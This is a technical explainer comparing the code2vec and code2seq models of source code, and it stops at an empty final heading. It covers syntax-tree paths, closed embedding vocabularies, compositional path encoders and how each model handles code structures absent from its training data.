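# Closed vocabularies and compositional encodings in models of code: can a learned model handle structures it never saw in training?

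## Syntax trees, learned vectors and three kinds of unseen structure

A model of code is a machine-learning system that takes part of a program as input and predicts something about it, such as a function's name, a comment, or the next line. Programmers rarely write exactly the same thing twice, so most of the model's input differs in some respect from every example in its training data. Before training, its designers decide which pieces of code get their own learned representation and which get one computed from smaller pieces, and this choice partly determines how well the model handles unfamiliar code. Two models published in 2018, code2vec and code2seq, are useful to compare because they take much the same input but their designers made opposite choices. Even when a design guarantees that the model has *some* representation for a new structure, the model may still get the structure wrong.

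### From a method to its paths

Here is a short Java method that counts the lines of a text:

```java
int countLines(Scanner in) {
    int count = 0;
    for (; in.hasNextLine(); in.nextLine()) {
        count++;
    }
    return count;
}
```

A compiler does not work on this text directly. A parser first turns it into an *abstract syntax tree* (AST), whose inner nodes are constructs such as loops and calls and whose leaves hold the names and values that the programmer typed. Semicolons and brackets disappear, because the shape of the tree already carries their information. Slightly simplified, with indentation marking which node sits under which, the tree is:

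```
Method
  Type "int"
  Parameter
    Type "Scanner"
    Name "in"
  Block
    Declaration
      Type "int"
      Name "count"
      Integer "0"
    For
      Call
        Name "in"
        Name "hasNextLine"
      Call
        Name "in"
        Name "nextLine"
      Block
        Increment
          Name "count"
    Return
      Name "count"
```

(The method's own name is missing on purpose, since it will be the thing to predict.)

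An *AST path* is the route through the tree from one leaf to another. Alon, Zilberstein and colleagues (2018), in *code2vec*, define it as a sequence n₁d₁n₂d₂…nₖdₖnₖ₊₁, where the first and last n are leaves, every n between them is an inner node, and each d is an arrow: ↑ for a step up to the parent, ↓ for a step down to a child. Take the leaf `hasNextLine` and the leaf `count` under Increment. The route climbs to the loop, which is their nearest common ancestor, and comes down on the other side:

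Name ↑ Call ↑ For ↓ Block ↓ Increment ↓ Name

Now suppose another programmer had written the loop as `while (in.hasNextLine()) { in.nextLine(); count++; }`. The method returns the same number, and the path between the same two leaves is:

Name ↑ Call ↑ While ↓ Block ↓ Increment ↓ Name

Five of the six nodes match. Alon, Levy and colleagues (2018) use a similar pair in *CODE2SEQ* to argue for using paths rather than plain text. Two methods count how often a character occurs in a string, one with a `for` loop and the other with a `do`-`while` loop. They have little text in common, but they contain paths that differ in a single node.

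Such paths can carry a lot of meaning. *A General Path-Based Representation for Predicting Program Properties* (Alon, Levy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of the JavaScript fragment `while (!d) { if (someCondition()) { d = true; } }`. The path from the first `d` to the second runs up through a negation to While, then down through If to an assignment. From that path alone, a programmer can guess that `d` is the flag that stops the loop, and a model trained on such paths proposed the name `done`.

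The path does not include the names. Swarna, Mathews and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Multiple Source Code Representations on Software Engineering Tasks*, point out that `flag = true` and `a = b` have the same path. A *path-context* is a triple that restores the names by adding the values at the two ends of the path. In the code2vec paper, the statement `x = 7;` yields ⟨x, NameExpr ↑ AssignExpr ↓ IntegerLiteralExpr, 7⟩. In the counting method, one of the path-contexts is ⟨hasNextLine, Name ↑ Call ↑ For ↓ Block ↓ Increment ↓ Name, count⟩. That method's tree has twelve leaves, which make 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs, each with its own path. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the method's length, so practical systems cap the length of paths and work with a sample.

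### A table with one row per item

A neural network computes with numbers, so the symbols a parser produces must first be converted into vectors. The standard tool for this is an *embedding table*, a grid of numbers with one row for each item on a list and, typically, a few hundred columns. Given an item's number, say 17, the table returns row 17, which is the item's vector. PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, provides a ready-made version called *Embedding*, which its documentation describes as "a simple lookup table" for "a fixed dictionary and size".

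The rows start as random numbers. Each training example then shifts the rows it uses slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, until items with similar roles tend to have similar rows. Nothing about an item's spelling or inner structure goes into its row. If the For path above is item 17 and the While path is item 40,212, their rows start out unrelated and become similar only if both paths appear often enough in similar methods.

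A table of the same kind can serve for output. Suppose the model has condensed a method into a vector v. To pick a label, it multiplies v number by number with the row of each label and adds up the products, so that each label y gets a score s(y). A function called *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities:

q(y) = exp(s(y)) / Σ exp(s(z)), where the sum runs over every label z in the table.

If three labels, `count`, `size` and `contains`, have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00. These add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Because the probabilities total 100% for any method, a model with only these labels will assign one of them even to a method that reverses an array, possibly with high confidence. It can't output `reverse`, because that name has no row and so receives no score or probability.

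An input item without a row, called *out-of-vocabulary* (OOV) in the literature, has no vector. The system must either drop it or use the row of a special "unknown" symbol that all missing items share. Such items are common in code. The survey *Deep Learning for Code Intelligence* (2024) attributes this to developers' freedom to invent names, which keeps the list of distinct names growing with the corpus. According to *A Simple Approach for Handling Out-of-Vocabulary Identifiers in Deep Learning* (2020), modern datasets may contain millions of distinct identifiers, of which fewer than 1% occur frequently. Systems commonly keep the most frequent names and replace all others with the unknown symbol, because a full table would be enormous and the row of a name that occurred only twice would be nearly meaningless.

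Replacing names outside the vocabulary with an unknown symbol makes them indistinguishable. If `my_x` and `my_y` are both outside it, `my_x - my_y` becomes unknown minus unknown. The symbol is a bigger problem in the model's output. *Code Completion using Neural Attention and Byte Pair Encoding* (2020) points out that a tool is not much help if it predicts "unknown" as the next word of a program.

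### Closed and compositional, at which level?

A model's *atoms* are the items that have rows of their own. A *closed vocabulary* is a set of atoms that the designers fix at training time, and the model cannot accept as input or produce as output anything outside it. A *compositional encoding* is a rule that computes the representation of a whole from its atoms and their arrangement. Nearly every model is both closed and compositional, at different levels of detail, so models can't be sorted into one kind or the other.

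Code2vec's table has one row per path, so the model cannot represent a path outside the table. It has no table of whole methods and instead computes a method's vector as a weighted average over the method's path-contexts. Alon and colleagues fairly call this mechanism compositional, because it covers collections of path-contexts that never occurred together in training. In the code2seq paper, three of the same authors write that no previous model using syntactic relations, including code2vec, was compositional. Both statements are true, because the first is about methods made of paths and the second is about paths made of nodes.

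In linguistics, the principle of compositionality holds that the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and on how they combine. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, note that this principle has no content until someone specifies what the parts are. Otherwise, one could treat every sentence as a single part, look up its meaning in a long list, and still satisfy the principle.

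Composition also has to stop somewhere. Ram, Klinger and Gray (2024), in *What makes Models Compositional?*, define a compositional function of an input X = x₁, …, x_L by four components. An encoder e turns each token and its position into a vector. A diagram D(X) lays down which vectors combine with which. A function g does the combining, again and again along the diagram, and a function h reads the answer off the result. For one input of five tokens this gives

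f(X) = h(g(g(e₁, e₂), g(g(e₃, e₄), e₅))), with eᵢ short for e(xᵢ, i).

At any depth of nesting, the innermost terms are values of e, and e accepts only tokens from a given input dictionary. Every compositional encoding is therefore built from a closed set of atoms. Code2seq, which builds the vector of a path from its nodes, uses at most 364 symbols for nodes and their positions among their siblings. For a model that works character by character, the closed set is the alphabet.

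With composition, then, the closed set is at a level where new members seldom appear. Java gains a new construct every few years, whereas its programmers coin new names every day.

### Three kinds of novelty

An *unseen atom* is a part with no row in the table. For example, Java added lambda expressions, a short notation for small functions, in 2014. If a node-by-node model is trained on older code and then given `lines.forEach(s -> print(s))`, the tree contains a Lambda node that has no row, and no rule for combining parts can supply one.

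An *unseen combination* is a new arrangement of parts that all occurred in training. Suppose the training data include the For version of the counting loop and While loops that do other things, but no While loop with a call as its condition and an increment in its body. Then `while (in.hasNextLine()) { in.nextLine(); count++; }` is an unseen combination.

A structure has *unseen size* if it is longer or deeper than any in training, for instance `for (...) for (...) for (...) for (...) count++;` when no training example nested more than two loops.

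*Compositional generalisation* is correct behaviour on unseen combinations. The test conditions are usually strict. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) requires both the parts and the rules for combining them to occur in training, but excludes every test combination from the training set. For example, a model trained on "jump twice after run" and "run and turn left" should handle "jump twice and turn left". Hupkes and colleagues test this ability as systematicity and distinguish it from productivity, their term for handling sequences longer than those in training.

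The way in which a piece of code is new depends on the model as well as the code. For code2seq, the While path is a new arrangement of nodes that appeared in training. If the path is missing from code2vec's table, it is an unseen atom for that model, which does not compose paths from their nodes.

These kinds of unseen structure also tend to occur together, since deeper nesting produces new paths and can bring in new parts. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) gives an example with programs in a small artificial language. Its programs of depth two contain 52 different operations, and only 17 of these also occur in the training programs of depth one, because operations such as `fill` need an argument that a depth-one program cannot supply. A poor score at depth two could therefore reflect the depth or just the unfamiliar operations. To separate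 the two, the study sorted 500 test programs by their outermost operation and gave Qwen3-8B, a language model that had also had a little training at depth two, 64 attempts at each. The model solved 25.1% of the programs whose outermost operation had occurred at depth one, and 13.2% of the rest. Familiar parts evidently helped, though the model still failed on about three quarters of the programs with a familiar outermost operation. Some of the gap between the two groups may also exist because operations that take several arguments are probably harder to use, familiar or not.

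### Predicting a method's name

Much of the early evidence on code2vec and code2seq comes from a single task, predicting a method's name from its body. The data are easy to collect, since every method in a public repository already has a name, and a decent name summarizes the method in about three words. Research on the task continues with large language models, for example in *Understanding before Naming! Enhancing LLM-based Method Name Prediction with Code Summarization* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

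Demanding the exact name would punish near misses as hard as nonsense, so researchers usually score the words inside the name, its *subtokens*. Splitting `countLines` at the capital gives count and lines. Precision P is the share of predicted subtokens that occur in the true name, recall R is the share of true subtokens that occur in the prediction, and *subtoken F1* is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R). For the true name `countLines`:

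| Prediction | Shared subtokens | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `count` | 1 | 1/1 | 1/2 | 0.67 |
| `countBlankLines` | 2 | 2/3 | 2/2 | 0.80 |
| `linesCount` | 2 | 2/2 | 2/2 | 1.00 |
| `numberOfRows` | 0 | 0/3 | 0/2 | 0 |

The measure takes no account of order or synonyms. It also scores `countBlankLines` above `count`, though most programmers would probably prefer a vague name to a false one. To check how much this matters, Liu and colleagues asked six experienced developers to rate names for 100 Java and Python methods. For names from five language models, the rank correlation between F1 and the human ratings ranged from −0.03 to 0.40, depending on the model and the language. The developers also rated the original programmers' names lower on average than those from any of the five models. F1 is best read as agreement with the name some programmer chose, so it is usable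 for comparing two models on the same data but weak for judging whether a name is good.

Researchers also have to divide the methods into training and test data. A *split by file* shuffles the files of all projects together before dividing them, so files from one project can end up in both sets. Code2vec split 10,072 Java repositories this way. A *split by project* assigns each project entirely to one set. Code2seq used this stricter split, on the grounds that method names leak between the files of a project and that such files often contain duplicates. If a model trains on a file with a `countLines` method and is tested on a neighbouring file with a near copy, it can score well from memory.

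Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Evaluation Methodologies on Code Summarization*, match such choices to different uses. Shuffling the methods of all projects together suits a developer who has documented part of a project and wants help with the rest. Keeping projects apart suits a developer whose project the model has no data on. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) describes the question behind a split by repository in the same way. Of 18 earlier papers that Nie and colleagues reviewed, 15 mixed projects and only four kept them apart.

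The split by project is the more demanding test of structures absent from training, but it does not separate the kinds of novelty. A new project may contain new names, new arrangements and deeper nesting together, and a single F1 for the whole test set averages over these and over the many methods that contain nothing new. Telling them apart requires test data built for the purpose, in which known parts appear in combinations absent from training.

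## Models that store one vector for each syntactic pattern

Before code2vec, Alon and colleagues fed their AST paths to a *conditional random field* (CRF). Their version of this statistical model stores one number for each combination of items in the training data. Code2vec uses much the same paths but stores a vector for each item, so it can also score combinations that were not in the training data.

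### One number for each combination

Suppose a CRF has to name the line-counting method. For the candidate name `countLines`, it looks up a number for each of the method's path-contexts. One of these numbers belongs to the combination of `hasNextLine`, the For path, `count` and the name `countLines`, and it measures how well that path-context goes with that name. The CRF adds up the numbers for each candidate name y and turns the totals into probabilities:

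P(y) = exp(Σ w(xₛ, p, xₜ, y)) / Z

The sum runs over the method's path-contexts ⟨xₛ, p, xₜ⟩, w is the stored number, and Z is whatever makes the probabilities total 100%.

Training creates a number only for combinations that occur in the training data. If `hasNextLine`, the For path, `count` and `countLines` each occurred thousands of times but never all four together, the CRF has no number to look up, and this path-context can't help it choose `countLines`.

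Storing so many combinations also takes a lot of memory and time. Training the CRFs took Alon and colleagues over 200 GB of memory and up to 100 hours. They also tried a model based on word2vec, a method for learning word vectors, and it needed only 10 GB and at most five hours. It found the right name for 40.4% of JavaScript variables, compared with 67.3% for the CRFs. They call the comparison anecdotal because the two algorithms solve slightly different tasks, but they suggest that the word2vec model did worse because it gave every context the same weight, however informative it was. Code2vec learns the weights as well as the vectors.

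### From path-contexts to a code vector

The encoder takes a method's path-contexts and ignores those whose paths exceed a maximum length or width, where width measures how far apart the path's two branches are among the children of the node where they meet. It samples up to 200 of the rest per method. This is enough for most methods, because the average method has about 200 available, and raising the limit to 300 didn't improve the results.

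Next come the lookups. Code2vec has one table for the names and values at the ends of paths and another for the paths themselves. Each row holds d numbers, with d = 128 in the final model. For the path-context ⟨xₛ, p, xₜ⟩, the encoder fetches three rows and puts them end to end:

cᵢ = [value(xₛ); path(p); value(xₜ)]

The result has 3 × 128 = 384 numbers, but so far the three parts merely sit side by side. A combining layer mixes them:

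c̃ᵢ = tanh(W · cᵢ)

W is a learned grid of numbers, the same for every path-context, and tanh squeezes each result into the range from −1 to 1. The layer lets a path matter a great deal between some names and very little between others. When Alon and colleagues removed it, the model reached the same final F1 but took about twice as long to get close. Without the layer, a path-context's attention score is the sum of separate contributions from the path and its two ends, so interactions between the three apparently added little on this task.

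The last part of the encoder, *attention*, is a weighted average with learned weights. Code2vec has a single attention vector a, which it learns together with everything else. It multiplies each c̃ᵢ number by number with a, adds up the products, and applies softmax to the resulting scores:

αᵢ = exp(c̃ᵢ · a) / Σ exp(c̃ⱼ · a), where the sum runs over all the method's path-contexts j.

The *code vector*, which represents the whole method, is then

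v = Σ αᵢ c̃ᵢ

As a small example, suppose a method has three path-contexts with vectors (0.9, 0.1), (0.2, 0.8) and (−0.5, 0.3). If a is (2, 1), their scores are 1.9, 1.2 and −0.7. Softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.637, 0.316 and 0.047, so the third path-context hardly affects the code vector, which is (0.61, 0.33).

Learning the weights raised code2vec's F1 to 58.4, from 49.4 with equal weights for all path-contexts. When the model had to pick a single path-context for each method, its F1 was 38.5.

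To predict a name, code2vec compares v with the row of every whole method name in a third table.

Alon and colleagues show the weights for a method called `contains`, which searches a field named `elements` for a given object. The path-context with the highest weight, 0.23, runs from `elements` to the value `true` along this path:

Name ↑ FieldAccess ↑ Foreach ↓ Block ↓ IfStmt ↓ Block ↓ Return ↓ BooleanExpr

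A programmer who reads the path node by node can more or less work out that the method goes through the elements of a field, checks a condition for each, and returns true if the condition holds. Code2vec's encoder instead treats the whole path as a single row number, and the vector in that row depends on the methods in the training set that contain exactly this path.

### Scoring combinations that never occurred

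Let |X| be the number of distinct names and values, |P| the number of paths and |Y| the number of method names. A CRF that stored a parameter for every possible combination of two values, a path and a method name would need on the order of |X|² · |P| · |Y| parameters. Code2vec stores a vector of length d for each item and computes the combinations, so it needs on the order of d · (|X| + |P| + |Y|) parameters.

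With a million values, a million paths and 300,000 method names, the CRF's formula gives 3 × 10²³ parameters, and code2vec's gives about 3 × 10⁸ with d = 128. In practice, a CRF stores only the combinations that occurred in training, a tiny fraction of the possible ones, so these figures exaggerate the difference. The CRF that Alon and colleagues trained for comparison had roughly twice as many parameters as code2vec and took about ten times as much memory. Its F1 was 49.9, against 58.4 for code2vec.

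Halving the number of parameters is a modest gain. The larger gain is in coverage, since code2vec can compute a score for any of the 3 × 10²³ combinations, while the CRF has numbers only for those in its training data.

This lets code2vec handle several kinds of new input. A method may contain path-contexts that never occurred together in training, because the weighted average works for any collection. A path-context may itself be new. Suppose the For path occurred only between `hasNext` and `total`, and `hasNextLine` and `count` occurred only with other paths. The triple ⟨hasNextLine, For path, count⟩ is then new, but each of its three parts has a row, so the encoder can combine them. A familiar path is also somewhat useful when the names at both ends are unfamiliar.

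Code2vec's higher F1 suggests that the scores it computes are often good. But code2vec differs from the CRF in other ways too, and most of the paths in the test set had appeared in training.

### A million paths with nothing in common

Code2vec can't represent a name, path or method label that was absent from training. It can also lack a vector for one that was present, because each table has a maximum size. In the slides for their 2019 conference talk, Alon and colleagues give limits of a million values, a million paths and 300,000 method names, and keep the most frequent of each. The default limits in their released code are similar, with 911,417 rows for paths.

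With the limits from the slides, the model's parameters add up as follows:

| Component | Size | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Names and values | 1,000,000 × 128 | 128,000,000 |
| Paths | 1,000,000 × 128 | 128,000,000 |
| Method names | 300,000 × 384 | 115,200,000 |
| Combining layer | 384 × 384 | 147,456 |
| Attention vector | 384 | 384 |

The model's 371 million parameters take up about 1.5 GB at four bytes each. More than 99.9% of them are in the table rows. W and a, which combine the vectors, make up about 0.04%.

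Much of the training of the 128 million path parameters is duplicated. The For path and the While path of the line-counting method have five of their six nodes in common, but each has its own row of 128 numbers, and training on one path doesn't change the other's row. If the training data contain thousands of examples of the For path and three of the While path, the model learns the While path's row from only those three.

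A table with a million rows also fills up quickly. The path in the `contains` example has six inner nodes. If the grammar allowed only ten constructs at each of those positions, there would be a million possible paths of that length alone. A table can still work because real programs use some of these paths far more than others, but changing a single node of a common path can easily produce a rare one.

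### How often is a path new?

Alon and colleagues considered building each path's vector from its nodes with a recurrent neural network (RNN), which processes a sequence one item at a time. They thought this might save space, but expected it to slow down both training and prediction, and judged it "not clearly better". More than 95% of the paths in the test set had also occurred in the training set, so there was little reason to use a slower encoder that could represent any path.

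Storing one vector per path makes training fast, because fetching a vector takes the same time however long the path is. Code2vec trained on more than 1,000 methods per second on a single graphics processor (GPU), which made a training set of 14 million methods practical. It reached 95% of its final F1 within six hours and its best result after 30 hours. The memory requirement was manageable too, since a standard GPU at the time had 12 GB. Alon and colleagues argued that a simple model with a lot of data was more efficient than a complex model with little, and called their choice "a little less expressive, more memory-consuming, but fast-to-train".

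Another of their experiments supports their claim, though they didn't use it for this purpose. They replaced every path in the test data with the unknown symbol, leaving the trained model only the names and values. F1 fell from 58.4 to 40.6, a loss of 17.8 points. If the loss is roughly proportional to the share of missing paths, 5% missing should lower F1 by less than one point. This crude estimate suggests that unseen paths only slightly reduced code2vec's average score on this test set.

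The claim that a node-by-node encoder would be no better has weaker support because it was an untested judgement. The alternative designs that Alon and colleagues tested changed the attention and the combining layer but kept the same encoding of paths.

The 95% figure comes from a split by file, and it would probably be lower with a split by project. Programmers tend to repeat their habits within a project, and neighbouring classes often have nearly the same structure, so a test file's paths are more likely to occur in training when the training set includes its neighbours. The drop need not be large, since paths contain no names and should carry over between projects better than identifiers do.

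The figure is also a share of paths, and a method contains many paths. Suppose 5% of all path occurrences were new and were spread randomly across methods. An average method with 200 paths would contain about ten new ones, and even the line-counting method, which has 66, would have a 97% chance of containing at least one.

In practice, new paths cluster in particular methods. Of the 66 paths in the line-counting method, 43 pass through the loop node. If a programmer replaces the loop with a construct that rarely occurs in that position, all 43 may be new, while the surrounding methods contain no new paths. So it's quite possible that most methods lose none of their structure and a few lose most of it. An average over the whole test set hides those few, which matter most to the question of unseen structures.

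Some paths did occur in training, but only rarely. In their earlier work on CRFs, Alon and colleagues warned that a long path might occur only once and that a model would then tie it too firmly to one label, which was one of their reasons for limiting path length. The same problem affects vectors. The released code2vec model went through its training data eight times, so a path that occurred in a single method could receive at most eight adjustments, all towards the same method name. Such a path counts as seen, but its row mostly records one example. In the code2seq paper, Alon and colleagues describe the earlier models as restricted to paths "that were observed enough times during training", which is a stricter limitation than the 95% figure reflects.

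Finally, the figure covers only paths, and code2vec relies more on names. When Alon and colleagues hid the names and values instead of the paths, F1 dropped to 12.3. The table of names is also closed, and new code introduces unseen names faster than unseen paths.

### Sparsity and the need for data

Data are *sparse* when most items occur too rarely for a model to learn much about them. Alon and colleagues list three sources of sparsity in code2vec, one for each table. `newArray` and `oldArray` have separate rows, although most of their letters are the same. Two paths that differ in one node also have separate rows, as do two method names made up largely of the same common words. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that these separate rows make the model large and increase the amount of training data it needs. They add that this may hurt the results, because smaller units would recur more often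 and could represent contexts absent from training. *JEMMA* (2022), which presents a dataset of Java code with ready-made inputs for code2vec and code2seq, also attributes large vocabularies, and the out-of-vocabulary items that result, to treating whole identifiers and paths as symbols.

The size of the unit a model stores greatly affects how many training examples each vector gets, as a rough calculation shows. If each of the 14 million training methods supplies 200 paths, there are 2.8 billion path occurrences. Spread over a million rows, that is at most 2,800 per row on average, and most rows will get far fewer because a small number of very common paths make up much of the total. If a model stores nodes instead, with about seven nodes per path and fewer than 400 kinds of node, the same data provide some 50 million occurrences per kind on average.

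code2vec should therefore do worse when training data are scarce, and it did. Alon and colleagues trained it on smaller samples, but their description of the results is ambiguous. With 20% of the data, F1 "drops in only 50%", which could mean that it fell by half, to about 29, or that it fell to about 50. With 5% of the data, it dropped "only to 30% of our top results", which most naturally means an F1 of about 17.5. That would fit a later result, in which code2vec scored 18.6 on a different dataset of about 700,000 methods, or about 5% of the original 14 million. The experiment reduced the data for all three tables together, so we can't tell from it how much of the loss was due to the paths.

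The CRF did even worse with little data. On the same dataset of 700,000 methods, split by project, its F1 was 6.7, which Alon and colleagues attribute to the sparsity of the paths and of the CRF. On four million methods, also split by project, its F1 was 25.1. Both scores are far below the 49.9 it reached on 14 million methods split by file, but that dataset differed in both size and kind of split, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more.

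A model can keep one row per pattern and still reduce sparsity by treating similar paths as the same. Alon and colleagues tried several such *path abstractions* with their CRF, on the task of naming Java variables. One of them, which keeps only the first, topmost and last nodes of a path, halved the training time and retained 95% of the accuracy. It reduces the While path of the line-counting method to Name, While, Name, a pattern that surely occurs in any large collection of Java code, so the path would no longer be new. But a path from the loop's condition to a decrement, or to a name nested three `if` statements deep, reduces to the same pattern, so the model can no longer distinguish these paths.

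## Models that build the vector of a pattern from its nodes

Unlike a path abstraction, code2seq keeps the whole path. It stores vectors for the nodes, and a small neural network computes the path's vector from them. Two paths that share most of their nodes therefore also share most of their trained parameters.

### From nodes to a path vector

Code2seq's node table has a row of 128 numbers for each of up to 364 symbols for node types and positions. *A Structural Model for Contextual Code Changes* (Brody, Alon and Yahav, 2020) uses similar paths to predict edits and attaches each node's position to its type, so a Block that is a second child differs from one that is a third child. If we ignore positions for now, the For path of the line-counting method is the sequence Name, Call, For, Block, Increment, Name.

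The encoder fetches the row of each node and feeds the rows, one at a time, into a recurrent neural network. Such a network keeps a list of numbers called the *hidden state* and updates it at every step. In the simplest version, the state after step t is

hₜ = tanh(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b)

where xₜ is the row of the current node and hₜ₋₁ is the previous state. The grids W and U and the list b come from training and are the same at every step, so the network can process a sequence of any length. Tai, Socher and Manning (2015), in *Improved Semantic Representations From Tree-Structured Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, describe the weakness of this version. During training, the signal that corrects the weights can shrink or grow exponentially over a long sequence, which makes it hard to learn connections between distant items.

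A *long short-term memory* network (LSTM) reduces this problem by adding a second list, the memory cell c, and three *gates*, which are lists of numbers between 0 and 1:

- input gate: i = σ(Wᵢ xₜ + Uᵢ hₜ₋₁ + bᵢ)
- forget gate: f = σ(W_f xₜ + U_f hₜ₋₁ + b_f)
- output gate: o = σ(Wₒ xₜ + Uₒ hₜ₋₁ + bₒ)
- proposed new content: u = tanh(Wᵤ xₜ + Uᵤ hₜ₋₁ + bᵤ)
- new memory cell: cₜ = i ⊙ u + f ⊙ cₜ₋₁
- new hidden state: hₜ = o ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

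Here σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number. Suppose one number in the memory cell is 0.8, its forget gate is 0.9, the proposed content is −0.4 and the input gate is 0.5. The new number is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.52. With an output gate of 0.7, the hidden state is 0.7 × tanh(0.52), or about 0.33.

Code2seq runs two LSTMs over each path, one from the first node to the last and the other in the opposite direction. For predicting method names, each has a state of 128 numbers. The path's vector consists of the two final states end to end:

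encode_path(v₁…vₗ) = [hₗ→; h₁←]

This formula leaves out the arrows in code2vec's paths. In `open(); for (...) { read(); }`, the path from `open` to `read` has the node types Name, Call, Block, For, Block, Call, Name. In `for (...) { read(); } close();`, the path from `read` to `close` has the same sequence of types, although the loop contains the first name instead of the second. Only the positions distinguish the two paths, because the loop is the second child of its block in one case and the first in the other.

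### The For path and the While path

The next table compares the LSTM states for the two paths after each node, again without positions.

| Node | Forward LSTM | Backward LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Name (`hasNextLine`) | identical | different |
| Call | identical | different |
| For or While | different | different |
| Block | different | identical |
| Increment | different | identical |
| Name (`count`) | different | identical |

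Five of the twelve states are numerically identical. In five others, the LSTM applies the same weights to the same node vector but starts from a different state. Only the remaining two steps involve a different node vector.

Including a position in every symbol reduces the overlap. The loop's block is the third child of For but the second child of While, and the increment moves from first to second place inside the block. Three of the six symbols therefore differ, and only three of the twelve states are identical.

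Both halves of the path vector come from final states, which differ between the two paths in either case. How close the two vectors are depends on the trained weights and the trained rows for For and While. Without positions, the path vectors would be equal if the two rows were equal. The rows can become similar because training updates each one on every path that contains its construct. An example of the For path also adjusts the rows for Name, Call, Block and Increment and the weights of both LSTMs, all of which the While path uses. This is why Alon and colleagues claim that the encoder can generalise when one path contains a For node and the other a While.

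### Names at the ends of a path

For the names and values at the two ends, code2seq splits each name into subtokens, looks up a vector for each and adds the vectors:

encode_token(w) = Σ E(s), where the sum runs over the subtokens s of w.

`newArray` and `oldArray` both use the vector for `array`. If a programmer invents `newestArray`, the encoder can build a vector for it as long as `newest` and `array` are both in the table.

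However, a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so `intToString` and `stringToInt` get identical vectors even though they do opposite things. The code that Alon and colleagues released also uses only the first five subtokens of an input name, so `setMaxConnectionsPerServerGroup` loses its last word. New names are a smaller problem here than in code2vec, but a subtoken outside the table still has no vector of its own.

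The last layer of the encoder puts the path vector and the two name vectors end to end and mixes them:

z = tanh(W_in [encode_path(v₁…vₗ); encode_token(value(v₁)); encode_token(value(vₗ))])

This does the same job as code2vec's combining layer. The encoder produces one such z for each of up to 200 sampled paths. The code2seq decoder builds the method name word by word, taking a new weighted average of these z vectors for each word.

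### Fewer parameters and more computation

An LSTM with inputs and states of 128 numbers has four sets of weights, one for each of its three gates and one for the proposed content. Each set has two 128 × 128 matrices and a list of 128 numbers, so one LSTM has 4 × (2 × 16,384 + 128) = 131,584 parameters.

| What the model stores | Size | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Node symbols | 364 × 128 | 46,592 |
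| Two LSTMs | 2 × 131,584 | 263,168 |
| Together, for all composed paths | | 309,760 |
| A million stored paths, as in code2vec | 1,000,000 × 128 | 128,000,000 |

Code2seq's path encoder is about 400 times smaller than code2vec's table, and it does not grow when new paths are added. Most of the model still consists of tables of words, however. The subtoken table, with up to 190,000 rows of 128 numbers, can account for 24.3 million of the model's 37 million parameters.

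Building each path's vector from its nodes saves memory but requires more computation. For 200 paths of six nodes each, the two LSTMs take 2,400 steps, whereas code2vec looks up 200 path vectors.

### What the formulas guarantee

If every symbol in a path has a row, the encoder produces a vector for that path, whether or not the path occurred in training. The encoder is defined for all 364⁹ (about 10²³) sequences of nine symbols, although most of them could never occur in a valid program.

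These models still have no learned vector for a Lambda node if Lambda has no row in the embedding table. If the system replaces Lambda with the unknown symbol, the other nodes on the path keep their vectors, whereas code2vec loses the entire path.

In principle the LSTMs also accept paths of any length, but Alon and colleagues limited paths to nine nodes for practical reasons. For example, the path from `count` in a return statement to `count++` inside two nested loops, each with its own braces, has nine nodes: Name, Return, Block, For, Block, For, Block, Increment, Name. A third loop brings it to eleven, so code2seq leaves the path out and has no direct connection between the two names. The limit applies in both training and testing, so the model almost never receives a path of a length it didn't see in training.

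The formulas don't guarantee that a vector is useful. If all the LSTM weights were zero, every gate would be 0.5, the proposed content would always be 0, and every path would get a vector of 256 zeros. Alon and colleagues write that their model can "represent and use *any* syntactic path in any unseen example". The formulas guarantee that it can represent any path of up to nine nodes with known symbols, but whether it can use that path depends on training, and only experiments can test this.

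Rabin, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models*, ran an experiment similar to the example of the two loops. They replaced `for` loops with equivalent `while` loops, and the reverse, in about 78,000 cases and compared the predicted method names before and after. Code2seq's prediction changed in 44% of cases and code2vec's in 52%. These figures include changes from one wrong name to another, and they aren't a clean test of unseen combinations because both kinds of loop are common in training data. But a model can evidently give different names to two methods that share most of their computation.

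The difference was larger when Rabin and colleagues swapped two independent statements, which changed code2vec's prediction in 65% of cases and code2seq's in 43%. A swap reverses the path between the statements. Code2vec has a separate row for the reversed path, while code2seq processes every path in both directions. Rabin and colleagues think this probably explains the difference.

### Combining children into parents

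A path covers only a thin slice of the tree. The *tree LSTM* of Tai and colleagues, which they designed for English sentences, instead computes a vector for every node from the vectors of its children. Its atoms are the vectors of the individual words or, for code, of node types and names. The computation starts at the leaves and ends at the root, whose vector represents the whole program. A node can have several children, so each child k gets its own forget gate:

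c = i ⊙ u + Σ fₖ ⊙ cₖ

In the line-counting method, the vector of `For` would depend on the vectors of its two calls and its block. The same rule applies at every level, so it can compute a vector for unseen combinations and for trees deeper than any in training.

Tai and colleagues give two versions. The first adds up the children's hidden states and uses the sum to compute every gate except the forget gates. It accepts any number of children but ignores their order, so if a Minus node has just two children, `a - b` and `b - a` get the same vector. The second keeps the order by using separate weights for each position, but it needs a fixed maximum number of children, N. Its forget gates alone need N² weight matrices, because each child's gate depends on all the children. With N = 10 and vectors of 128 numbers, those matrices contain 1.6 million parameters. A block of eleven statements still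 wouldn't fit unless the designers first rearranged the tree into nested pairs.

Both versions also compress each subtree into a single vector before combining it with the rest of the tree. `hasNextLine` and `count` are combined only at the For node, when each is already part of the vector of a larger subtree. In *PassSum*, Niu, Li and colleagues (2026) object to encoding subtrees separately because, if two names in the same subtree relate differently to a third name elsewhere, the model has to recover both relations from one vector. Alon and colleagues similarly suspect that tree LSTMs capture mostly local properties, while paths connect distant names directly.

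### Passing messages along edges

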